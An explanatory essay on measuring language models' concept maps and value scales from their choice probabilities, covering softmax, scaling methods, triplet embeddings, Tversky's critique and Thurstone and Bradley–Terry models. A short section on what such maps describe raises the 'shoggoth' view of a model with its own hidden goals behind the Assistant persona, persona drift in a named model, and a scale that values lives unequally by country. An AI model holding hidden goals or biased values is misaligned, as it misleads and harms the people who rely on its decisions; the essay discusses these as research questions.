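# Recovering a language model's concepts and values from its graded choices

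## What a model's unchosen options could tell us

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their users see only the words the model produces. But for each word, the model also computes a probability for every word it could have produced instead. An experimenter can ask it the same question hundreds of times and count the answers. Psychologists and economists have long collected similar data from people to map how they organise concepts and measure what they value. Researchers are now trying the same methods on language models. They use the model's graded alternatives, which are the options it did not choose and how strongly it favoured each.

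### From a prompt to a probability for every option

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It starts from a prompt, the text that a user supplies, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that every probability is positive and they add up to one. The program usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

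One more number enters before softmax. The operator can divide all the logits by a temperature, T. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words and the prompt "So long and thanks for".

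| Next word | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The operator's choice of temperature changes how strongly a model appears to favour its most likely word, but it doesn't change the order of the words. Halving the temperature makes that word's lead look much larger and the last word a quarter as likely, without changing the network. The most likely word has a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 0.1, but all four words have probabilities of about 0.25 at a temperature of 100.

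Anyone who knows the temperature T can calculate the gap between two logits from their probabilities. The gap equals T times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For "all" and "the", this gives about 0.3 in either column, which is the difference between their logits, 1.2 and 0.9. The logits themselves can't be recovered this way, because adding 5 to all four would leave every probability unchanged.

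These probabilities have nothing to do with values yet, since "all" is the most likely next word only because English text tends to continue that way. A token's probability starts to bear on preference only when the prompt makes the token stand for a choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses a question about two investment portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how much returns vary) of 10%, and option B has 12% and 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token should be A or B. The difference between their logits measures how strongly the model favours the safer or the more profitable portfolio. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so the experimenter has to check that A and B together hold nearly all of it.

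Single letters are popular as answers because their probabilities are easier to compute and compare. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the probability of the first token multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. "Charles Darwin" takes at least two steps, and longer answers tend to score lower just because they are longer.

### Two sorts of data

Similarity data record how alike a respondent judges two things to be. The experimenter may ask for a rating ("how similar are these two colours?") or show three items and ask which is the odd one out. Preference data record which of two things, such as portfolios or outcomes, the respondent favours.

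The odd-one-out question shows what the unchosen options add. Suppose a model is asked which of robin, penguin and bat is the odd one out, and it puts 0.55 on bat, 0.40 on penguin and 0.05 on robin (the figures are made up). Its answer is "bat", but the probabilities also show that penguin was a close second and robin was unlikely. This fits a concept of "bird" with robin near the centre and penguin near the edge. A second model that put 0.98 on bat would give the same answer, but its probabilities would suggest a rather different map of the concepts, with penguin closer to robin.

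Similarity judgments can be used to map concepts. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect judgments for many pairs of items, arrange them in a table, and apply multidimensional scaling. This places the items as points in space so that the distances between them match the judged dissimilarities. When people judge colours, the points form the colour wheel. Preference judgments are used to make a scale instead. Each outcome gets a utility, a number chosen so that higher numbers predict preference. A set of these scales, for lives, money, animals or freedoms, makes up a map of value.

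Neither sort of data can replace the other. War and famine are close together on a map of concepts, but their closeness doesn't show which is worse. A cured patient and a rescued painting might have the same position on a scale of value without being alike in any other way.

### Base models, assistants, and two ways to get the numbers

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or the next exam question. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that on pairs of responses in which a rater, usually a person, has marked one as better. This further training, which many researchers call post-training, produces an instruction-tuned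 model, which follows instructions and acts as an assistant.

The difference between base and instruction-tuned models affects what an experimenter can measure. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers first compared the probabilities of listed options because base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret. Instruction-tuned models answer readily, but in their own style. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *My Answer is C* that a reply may open with "Sure" or with a refusal. In those cases, an experimenter can still compare the probabilities of A and B at the first token, but the model was not about to answer with either letter.

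Reading a probability directly takes one pass through the network and gives the exact figure. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the experimenter can read the logit of every token. The companies that run closed models decide what to reveal. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced a Google service that returned scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post by a developer called J_Kvt, later reported that the service still worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned nothing for the newest models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support the feature. The last two sources are users' reports rather than company policy, but anyone who wants graded data from a leading closed model should expect to do without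 direct readings.

The alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, as one would with human subjects. This is slower and less precise. In the toy example, "that" should turn up about 8 times in 100 draws at a temperature of 1, give or take 3. At 0.5 it should turn up about twice, with about one chance in seven that it won't appear at all. An experiment of ordinary size would probably miss an option with a probability of one in ten thousand, though a direct reading would show it at once. If the temperature is close to zero, nearly all the answers will be identical, so the counts won't show the grading.

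Repetition does have one advantage when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many current models do. That reasoning varies from run to run, and the probability of the final A or B depends on it. A single run gives the probability for only one line of reasoning, so averaging over others requires repeated runs.

Asking a model for its own probabilities is not a safe substitute for either method, because its report may differ from the probabilities themselves. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates this with a grammatical example. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next token, or quote those words in a question and ask which word is most likely to follow. The two methods would give the same numbers if the model reported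 on itself perfectly, but they may differ because the question tests the model's ability to report as well as its grammar.

### What a recovered map might describe

Thousands of choices can fit a tidy map and still leave open what it is a map of. There are three main candidates.

The map may describe patterns in the training text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may link professors with male pronouns, and the high probability of "he" then reflects a habit of writers. A map of values could arise the same way if the outcomes near the top were those that people praise most often in print.

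The values recovered from a model's choices may describe a character that the model simulates. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining because predicting text well requires it. Their example is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants. They argue that post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think it reasonable to talk about the Assistant's preferences as we would David's, but much more doubtful to attribute preferences to the network itself.

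A map of this kind would describe the character in the setting where the experimenter asked, and it might not apply elsewhere. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the thing that has desires of a sort ("quasi-desires") to a single thread of conversation rather than to the model in the abstract. The character may change even within one thread. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes Llama 3.3 70B drifting away from the Assistant over a conversation with a simulated user in distress.

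A model's character comes at least partly from the text it was trained on. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and hypothesizes that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. If so, the assistant would inherit whatever values those fragments contain, including some that nobody intended.

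The map may instead describe a stable tendency in the model that shapes its choices whatever role it plays and however the question is worded. Researchers disagree about how much of this to expect. Marks and colleagues lay out a range of views without claiming to know which is right. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

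*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that certain directions in the internal activity of the model OLMo-3, each corresponding to a character trait, are present within the first 0.22% of pretraining and can still be used to steer the model after post-training. So the model's way of representing traits lasts. This doesn't show that its values last, because an experimenter can push the model either way along such a direction.

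The candidates predict different results. If a map describes the text, the base model should already show much the same pattern. If it describes the Assistant, the pattern should shift when the prompt assigns another role. If it describes a stable tendency, the pattern should persist across new roles and wordings, and appear in the model's actions as well as its choices from a list. Buchanan and Foster ask whether a model's default choices are steady enough to count as a preference at all, which is the minimum requirement.

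Suppose a fitted scale ranks the lives of people from one country above those of people from another. If the scale reflects the text, the ranking is an ugly fact about the text, which may or may not affect what the system does. If it belongs to the Assistant, developers have to check the settings in which people use the assistant, and they can try to train the character differently. If it is a stable feature of the model, it will persist wherever people use the model, including in situations nobody tested. This last case is the most worrying for people who hand decisions to the model, because they can't specify in advance what they would want in every situation, and the model's defaults fill the gaps. Marks and colleagues make the same distinction for developers, noting that if the Assistant accounts for everything the system does, making the system safe only requires giving that character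 safe intentions, but if it doesn't, knowing the character is not enough to make the system safe.

### Why people are the comparison

There is no correct answer to how alike a robin and a penguin are, or to how much money should outweigh a risk. A map from a model therefore has to be compared with another map. Human maps are the obvious choice, because models learn mostly from human writing and people have to live with the systems' decisions.

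The methods also come from the study of people. Nobody can look inside two people's minds to settle whether they experience a colour the same way, a question that goes back to John Locke. Cognitive scientists instead infer how a mind organises things from patterns in behaviour. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) observe in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that this approach transfers well to other systems. Some of its difficulties transfer too. Human subjects tend to give the answers they think the experimenter wants or society approves of. Ku and colleagues see a parallel in models that have learned cautious replies in post-training, since these replies may not match the models' underlying associations.

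Two people given the same judgment task never agree completely, so a fair test compares the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. A close match on concepts is fairly good evidence that the model groups things in a way people would recognise. It shows less about values, because people disagree about what matters, both within and between countries, and a model could reproduce their average choices along with their prejudices.

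## Turning similarity judgments into a map

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances or judged dissimilarities into a map. This is the reverse of measuring the distances between towns on a map with a ruler and listing them in a table.

### Classical scaling

The basic method, classical scaling, goes back to a 1952 paper by the psychologist Warren Torgerson. Van der Klis and Tellings (2020) explain it for linguists who want to map meanings across languages in *Generating semantic maps through multidimensional scaling*. To see the steps, suppose three towns lie on a straight road, with 3 km from A to B, 6 km from B to C and 9 km from A to C.

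The analyst first squares every distance, which gives 9, 36 and 81, with zeros for each town's distance to itself. The next step is double centring. From each squared distance the analyst subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds the mean of the whole table and multiplies the result by −½. The row means are 30, 15 and 39 and the overall mean is 28, so the entry for A and B becomes −½ × (9 − 30 − 15 + 28) = 4. The whole table becomes:

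| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | −20 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| C | −20 | −5 | 25 |

Each entry is now the product of two towns' positions, measured from the average position of all three. A town's entry with itself is its squared distance from that average, so A is 4 km away, B is 1 km away and C is 5 km away. C's entries with A and B are negative, so C is on the opposite side of the average from them.

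You can read the positions of three towns on a line directly from the table, but for fifty items in several dimensions, a computer finds the positions by calculating the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, treated as a matrix, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows. Here, the multiplication makes the list (−4, −1, 5) 42 times as large, so its eigenvalue is 42. An eigenvector gives positions when it is scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to its eigenvalue. The squares of −4, −1 and 5 already add up to 42, so these numbers are the towns' positions. The other two eigenvalues are zero because the towns lie on a single line.

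Real judgments produce many nonzero eigenvalues. The analyst keeps the two or three largest, which account for most of the spread, and drops the rest. Some eigenvalues may be negative, which can't happen with true distances between points. Small negative ones are usually noise, but a large one suggests that no arrangement of points in ordinary space fits the table.

### Using only the order

Classical scaling treats dissimilarity ratings as distances. But a person who rates one pair of animals 3 for dissimilarity and another pair 9 probably doesn't mean that the second pair is exactly three times as far apart. In the early 1960s the psychologist Roger Shepard and the mathematician Joseph Kruskal developed nonmetric scaling, which uses only the order of the dissimilarities.

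The program begins with a trial map, often a random one, and measures the distances on it. It then looks for a second set of numbers that rise in the same order as the judged dissimilarities and are as close as possible to the distances on the map. Suppose three pairs, from least to most dissimilar, are 1, 3 and 2 apart on the trial map. The last two are in the wrong order, and the closest numbers in an acceptable order are 1, 2.5 and 2.5. Kruskal's stress measures the mismatch:

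stress = √[ Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² ]

where d is a distance on the map and d̂ is the corresponding number from the ordered set. Here the stress is √(0.5/14), or about 0.19. The program moves the points a little to reduce it, works out a new ordered set, and continues until the stress stops falling. Since it can get stuck at a poor solution, analysts usually run it from several starting maps.

The order of the pairs from most to least similar can be enough to determine a map when there are many items. Fifty items in a plane have 100 coordinates but form 1,225 pairs, and the points can't move far without putting some of those pairs in the wrong order. Three items form only three pairs, and some triangle will match any order of them, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the map is right.

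Throwing away the sizes of the gaps loses information about the map's shape. For example, the square roots of the distances between the three towns are 1.73, 2.45 and 3. The order hasn't changed, but the towns now form a right-angled triangle and need two dimensions instead of one. Both maps match the order perfectly, so a nonmetric program can't be used to determine which is the real one.

The analyst also has to choose the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions lowers stress or leaves it unchanged, because the points have more room. Van der Klis and Tellings describe the usual "elbow" method, which is to plot stress against the number of dimensions and stop where the curve flattens out. When the curve bends gently, two analysts may choose different numbers of dimensions.

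### Distances from choice probabilities

A model's graded alternatives are probabilities, so an experimenter needs a way to turn them into distances. Psychologists worked on this problem with identification tasks, in which people briefly see or hear an item and then name it. People confuse similar items more often, so their mistakes indicate which items are similar. Shepard (1957) proposed that the probability of confusing two items decays exponentially with the psychological distance between them.

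Confusions also depend on habits of response. Someone who likes to answer "car" will call many things a car, whatever they look like. The similarity-choice model, which Duncan Luce developed alongside Shepard's work, separates the two influences. The probability of answering j when the item is i is

p(j|i) = bⱼηᵢⱼ / Σₖ bₖηᵢₖ

where bⱼ is the respondent's bias towards the answer j and ηᵢⱼ is the similarity of i and j. The model assumes that similarity is the same in both directions and that each item has a similarity of 1 to itself. If one multiplies the two confusion probabilities for a pair and divides by the two probabilities of a correct answer, the biases and the sums cancel out. What remains is the square of the similarity, so

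ηᵢⱼ = √[ p(j|i) p(i|j) / ( p(i|i) p(j|j) ) ]

and the distance is −ln ηᵢⱼ. Here is an invented set of answers:

| Item shown | "dog" | "wolf" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| wolf | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| car | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

For dog and wolf, the similarity is √(0.18 × 0.18 / (0.80 × 0.80)) = 0.225, and the distance is about 1.49. For dog and car, the similarity is √(0.02 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.98)), or about 0.016, and the distance is 4.14. Wolf and car are also 4.14 apart. The map is a tall, thin triangle with dog and wolf at the base.

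This respondent calls a dog a car twice as often as the reverse. In the model, the distance between the two is the same in both directions, and the difference comes from bias, because "car" is about 1.6 times as attractive an answer as "dog".

The formula suits language models in one respect, because it depends only on ratios of probabilities. Changing the temperature therefore multiplies every distance by the same factor, so halving it doubles all the distances and leaves the shape of the map unchanged. Estimating the probabilities by counting answers is riskier, because a pair that the respondent never confuses has an estimated similarity of zero and therefore an infinite distance. Analysts sometimes replace a count of zero with a one, but the distance then depends on a made-up count.

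The formula gives a number for almost any table, even one that the model doesn't fit. One way to check the fit is to multiply the confusion probabilities around a circle of three items in each direction. The model requires the two products to be equal, a property called quasi-symmetry. In the invented table, the probability of calling a dog a wolf, times that of calling a wolf a car, times that of calling a car a dog, is 0.000036, and the product in the other direction is the same. Human data often lack this property. *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data* (De Soete, 1984) tested ten published tables of confusions and found systematic violations.

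Payoffs can also make the choice model fit poorly. Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, had two undergraduates sort sounds into eight levels of loudness. Their answers departed substantially from the choice model, especially when payoffs favoured some answers over others. They did not depart significantly from a model in which each sound makes an impression that varies randomly, and the listener compares that impression with fixed boundaries. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that incentives can change more than the bias terms.

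### Maps from triplets

Confusion rates are of little use for comparing very different items. Hardly anyone mistakes a dog for a car or a teapot, so these rates can't show which of the two is more like a dog. A triplet judgment still requires a comparison when none of the items look alike.

In one version, the respondent sees an item a and chooses which of b and c is more like it. Tamuz and colleagues proposed a model for this task in 2011, the crowd kernel, in which the probability of choosing b is

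p = (μ + d²ac) / (2μ + d²ab + d²ac)

where dab and dac are the distances from a to b and to c, and μ is a small positive constant. If b is 1 unit away, c is 2 units away and μ is 0.05, respondents should choose b about 79% of the time. The constant keeps the model from predicting a choice with certainty when two items sit at the same point.

The computer searches for the positions that make the observed choices most likely by minimising a loss, the sum of −ln p over all the choices people made. Choosing b in the example adds 0.23 to the loss and choosing c adds 1.58, so an unexpected choice affects the positions more than an expected one.

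The crowd kernel places items as points without indicating what the axes mean. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) introduced Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE) to find dimensions that people could recognise. SPoSE describes each object by a list of non-negative numbers, one for each dimension, with as many zeros as the data allow. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their values on each dimension. An odd-one-out question has three possible pairs to keep together, and SPoSE applies softmax to their similarities to get the probability of each.

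Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "kept at home", with dog at (1.5, 1), wolf at (1.6, 0) and car at (0, 1). The similarities are 2.4 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and car, and 0 for wolf and car. Softmax gives a 75% chance that car is the odd one out, 18% for wolf and 7% for dog. Of course, the program doesn't start with these dimensions. It has to find the values from the choices, by minimising

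loss = −Σ ln p(chosen pair) + λ Σ x

where the second sum adds up every value x for every object, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises values above zero. A dimension that does little to predict choices shrinks away.

Zheng and colleagues collected about 1.45 million judgments from online workers, who saw unlabeled photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The researchers chose so many objects partly to vary the context in which each one was judged. A tomato and milk go together when the third picture is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when the third is wine. The program began with 90 dimensions and ended with 49.

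To estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach, the researchers also asked about each of 1,000 new triplets 25 times. People disagreed so much that always predicting the majority's choice would match only 67.3% of individual answers. SPoSE matched 63.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and at most 49.3% for the word-based representations they tried. In a harder test, they removed every triplet containing two or more of 48 chosen objects and used the rest to predict how similar those objects were to one another. The predictions correlated at 0.90 with similarities from new judgments, so the map generalized beyond the answers used to build it.

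The dimensions themselves were less certain. Rerunning the program from different random starts gave between 47 and 50 dimensions, and any two runs shared about 39 that were closely correlated. So someone who interprets a dimension from a single run may be describing one that another run wouldn't produce.

*VICE: Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) revised the method to deal with this instability. For each object on each dimension, VICE estimates a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value, so one can calculate how likely the value is to be above zero. It assumes that most values are close to zero while the others can vary widely, which statisticians call a spike-and-slab prior. SPoSE's penalty assumes that values become smoothly less common further from zero, which didn't match the values SPoSE found. VICE then drops any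 dimension on which five or fewer objects have a value reliably above zero.

On the full set of object judgments, the two methods predicted equally well, but VICE used 44 dimensions on average and SPoSE used 52. About 87% of VICE's dimensions recurred across random starts, compared with 81% of SPoSE's. The differences were much larger for a set of 36 foods, where VICE used 5 dimensions and SPoSE used 16, and the recurrence rates were 87% and 63%. For a set of adjectives, the methods did not differ reliably in the number of dimensions or in how many recurred.

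### How many judgments are enough?

The 1,854 objects form more than a billion triplets, so Zheng and colleagues asked about little more than one in a thousand. A sample this small can be enough because the objects share dimensions. Once the program has given the otter a high score on an animal dimension, it can predict many untested comparisons.

Muttenthaler and colleagues derived a formula for a sufficient number of judgments. For m objects and d dimensions, with values rounded to five levels, it is

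n ≥ 50 × (m d ln 5 + ln 1000)

With that many random triplets, there is at least a 99.9% chance that the error rate in the sample understates the true error rate by less than 10 percentage points. For 1,854 objects and 50 dimensions, the formula requires about 7.5 million judgments, five times as many as the researchers had. It covers the worst case, and both methods did well with far fewer. In practice, the formula is useful for showing that doubling the number of objects or dimensions roughly doubles the number of judgments required.

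When trained on only 5% of the data, roughly 70,000 triplets, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, but VICE still did much better. A small experiment can therefore fail because of the method as well as the sample size.

All these judgments came from many people, and SPoSE treats disagreement between two people the same way as one person's inconsistency. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that a chef might group foods differently from other people. A map built from pooled judgments may describe an average that doesn't match any individual's judgments.

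### What the judgments leave open

Shifting, rotating or mirroring a map doesn't change the distances between its points. Distance data therefore can't determine the map's orientation, and the distances give no reason to prefer an axis that runs from small animals on the left to large ones on the right over an axis in any other direction. An analyst who names an axis based on the items near its ends is adding an interpretation to the data.

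SPoSE and VICE also have this problem, even though their dimensions often have obvious names. Rotating all the objects together doesn't change their similarities, so it doesn't change the predicted choices. Both methods favour one orientation because it has no negative values and many zeros. This preference helps if minds organise objects by a few positive qualities, but the choices alone can't establish that they do.

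The scale of the map is uncertain too. In SPoSE, choices are confident when similarities are large and nearly random when they are small. A respondent who sees the same relations but answers carelessly will therefore get a smaller map, as will a language model sampled at a higher temperature. A smaller map does not by itself show that the respondent finds everything more alike.

Researchers must remove these arbitrary differences before comparing two maps. Procrustes alignment moves both maps to a common centre, scales them to the same overall size, and rotates or reflects one to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between matching points. The remaining gaps show which items the maps place differently. When there are few items and many dimensions, rotation is flexible enough to make even unrelated maps fit closely. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels on one map and measuring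 the fit again.

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems' similarity tables directly, without turning them into maps. The researcher lists the similarity of every pair of items in each system and correlates the two lists. This allows a person's ratings to be compared with a network's internal activity, even though the two have very different dimensions. In their 2023 review, Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the idea to work by Shepard and Susan Chipman in 1970, which compared the relations among representations instead of the representations themselves. They add that such methods leave open whether two systems with matching relations capture the same information about the world.

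A high correlation can also hide a lot of disagreement. Twenty animals and twenty vehicles make 780 pairs, of which 400 contain one of each. If two systems agree only that animals are unlike vehicles, those 400 pairs can produce a strong correlation even when the systems arrange the animals very differently. Repeating the analysis within each group can reveal this. A test that treats the 780 pairs as independent will also make the result look more certain than it is, because each item appears in 39 of them.

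### Tversky's objections

Everything so far assumes that similarity behaves like distance. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that it often doesn't. Distances must obey three rules. A thing is at zero distance from itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. For similarity, Tversky thought the first rule problematic, the second false and the third unconvincing.

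Tversky's best evidence concerns the second rule. Given a choice of two sentences, 66 of 69 students preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". That could be a habit of speech, so he also asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, reversing the order of each pair for the second group. The ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country came second. The same asymmetry appeared in an experiment that didn't ask about similarity. People saw letters flashed on a screen and had to say whether each was the same as a standard letter. They wrongly said it was 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the strokes of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% when the letters were swapped.

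Tversky offered an example against the rule about detours, based on William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics. A map that places Cuba close to both can't place Jamaica and Russia very far apart, yet the two are not similar at all.

Tversky proposed to describe each thing as a set of features. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

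S(a,b) = θ f(A∩B) − α f(A−B) − β f(B−A)

where A∩B is the set of features they share, A−B contains those that only a has, and B−A contains those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People asked how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so α is larger than β.

Suppose China has ten equally salient features, North Korea has five, and they share four. Shared features have a weight of 1, features unique to the subject of the comparison have a weight of 0.6, and features unique to the other country have a weight of 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 2.2, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 3.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the question is how similar the two countries are to each other, neither is the subject, so the weights on their unique features should be equal and the asymmetry disappears. An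 experimenter can therefore create or remove an asymmetry by changing the wording.

Carol Krumhansl offered one of several defenses of maps in 1978. She suggested that people make finer distinctions where many items crowd together, so that judged dissimilarity increases with both the distance between two items and how crowded each one's surroundings are. This would explain the asymmetries while still treating items as points in space. *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis* (Corter, 1987) tested the idea by changing the crowding directly. In the first of six experiments, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses. Each group also saw three extra ellipses nearly identical to one target, and the target differed between groups. The crowding should have made the target seem less like the other ellipses, but it had no significant effect. Two more rating experiments and two on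 telling items apart also found no effect. Crowding affected only an identification task, in which people picked a name from a list. It seems to influence how people choose an answer rather than how similar things look to them, which is a reason for caution about distances computed from naming errors.

Robert Nosofsky's 1991 answer has held up better. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, summarises it as the view that many asymmetries reflect properties of individual items. The map can then stay symmetric, with an extra number for each item's prominence, much as the similarity-choice model gives each answer a bias. Johannesson had six people rate the similarity of each pair of nine countries in both directions. A model with one prominence number per country had an average error of 0.043, against 0.154 for a model that averaged the two directions. But the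 advantage disappeared when he withheld more than about 15 of the 72 ratings and tried to predict them.

Tversky's formula largely supports Nosofsky's answer. If the salience of a set is the sum of the salience of its features, the difference between S(a,b) and S(b,a) is (α − β) times the difference in salience between the two items. In the example, this is 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is the gap between 2.2 and 0.2. One number per item therefore accounts for every asymmetry the contrast model predicts. But De Soete found violations of quasi-symmetry, which show that real confusions can be asymmetric in ways that one number per item can't explain.

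The example of Jamaica and Russia is weaker evidence against the detour rule than it looks. Corter notes that adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity will always make the rule hold, and ratings have no natural zero to rule this out. If the dissimilarities are 2, 2 and 9, adding 5 makes them 7, 7 and 14, which just satisfies the rule. The constant is suspiciously large, though, because it makes the similar pairs half as far apart as the dissimilar pair, when they were originally less than a quarter as far apart. Tversky conceded that such examples don't necessarily refute the rule.

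Tversky preferred to represent objects by features rather than points, but *On the similarity of features* argues that people pick out features by judging what is similar, so features can't be the independent basis of similarity. Tversky accepted that any test of his model depends on how one interprets the features. When 40 students listed the features of 12 vehicles, with 70 seconds per vehicle, the number of features two vehicles shared had a correlation of 0.68 with other students' similarity ratings. This correlation is strong, but it depends on what the students happened to write down.

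The dispute also matters for artificial systems. Ku and colleagues note that these systems represent information as vectors, and that accounts of analogy as vector addition face criticisms like Tversky's. SPoSE is something of a compromise, since its non-negative dimensions act as graded features. If every value were 0 or 1, the similarity of two objects would be the number of features they share. Cuba could share "Caribbean" with Jamaica and "communist" with Russia while Jamaica and Russia shared nothing. But the method gives the same similarity in both directions, and an odd-one-out question doesn't make either item in a pair the subject of the comparison. An experimenter who wants to know whether a respondent finds North Korea more like China than China like North Korea has to ask about each direction separately.

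## Turning choices into a utility scale, and what the scale leaves open

Analysts use preference data to give each option a utility, but a perfectly consistent respondent reveals only the order of the options. If someone always picks a over b, b over c and a over c, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Analysts have to infer the sizes of the gaps from inconsistent choices. Someone who picks a over b 95 times in 100 presumably sees a bigger difference between the two than someone who picks a 55 times.

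### Thurstone's model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn such percentages into distances. Suppose a judge compares two samples of handwriting. Each sample produces a reaction on a scale of excellence, and the reaction varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone did not specify whether the reaction was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The most common reaction to a sample is its scale value, S, and the standard deviation of the reactions is its dispersion, σ. The judge picks whichever sample produces the higher reaction on that occasion.

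If the reactions follow normal distributions, the difference between them generally does too. Its mean is S₁ − S₂, and the judge picks sample 1 whenever the difference is above zero. The probability of this is

P(1 beats 2) = Φ[ (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) ]

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value, and r is the correlation between the two reactions. A generous mood raises both reactions and makes r positive. A contrast effect, in which one fine sample makes the other look worse, makes r negative.

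If r differs for every pair, nobody can solve the equations, because each new percentage adds another unknown. If r is the same for all pairs, five samples are enough. One sample's value serves as the zero and its dispersion as the unit, which leaves nine unknowns and ten pairs. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes equal dispersions and no correlation. The analyst converts the winning percentage into standard deviations and multiplies by √2 to get the distance between two samples. A sample that wins 73% of the time is 0.87 units above the other on the scale.

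Assuming equal dispersions can mislead. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example with three samples, where A's dispersion is two-thirds of B's and B's is two-thirds of C's. B is ahead of A by one A-dispersion, and C is ahead of B by one B-dispersion. Judges then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. An option that people judge erratically looks closer to the other options than it is. A vaguely worded outcome might have this problem when a language model compares it with others. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone offered a way to estimate the dispersions and a criterion for deciding whether to treat them as equal.

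### Bradley–Terry and Luce

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that is easier to compute. The log-odds of i beating j, which are the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other, equal the difference between the two scores:

ln[ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = uᵢ − uⱼ

Solving for the probability gives

P(i beats j) = exp(uᵢ) / [ exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ) ]

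Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from a condition on larger menus, where a menu is the set of options on offer. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third option leaves the odds between two others unchanged. Someone who is three times as likely to choose tea as coffee should still be three times as likely to do so when juice is on offer as well. To get from this to a formula, choose any option as a standard and let vᵢ be the odds of i against it. Since the odds don't depend on the menu, the probabilities within any menu are proportional to these numbers. They also have to add up to one, so

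P(i from a menu) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

Writing each v as exp(u) turns this into softmax, and a menu of two gives the Bradley–Terry model.

Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry are both random utility models, in which each option's value is the sum of a fixed part and a random part, and the respondent picks the option with the highest total. In Thurstone's model, the random parts are normally distributed. Bradley–Terry results when they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail.

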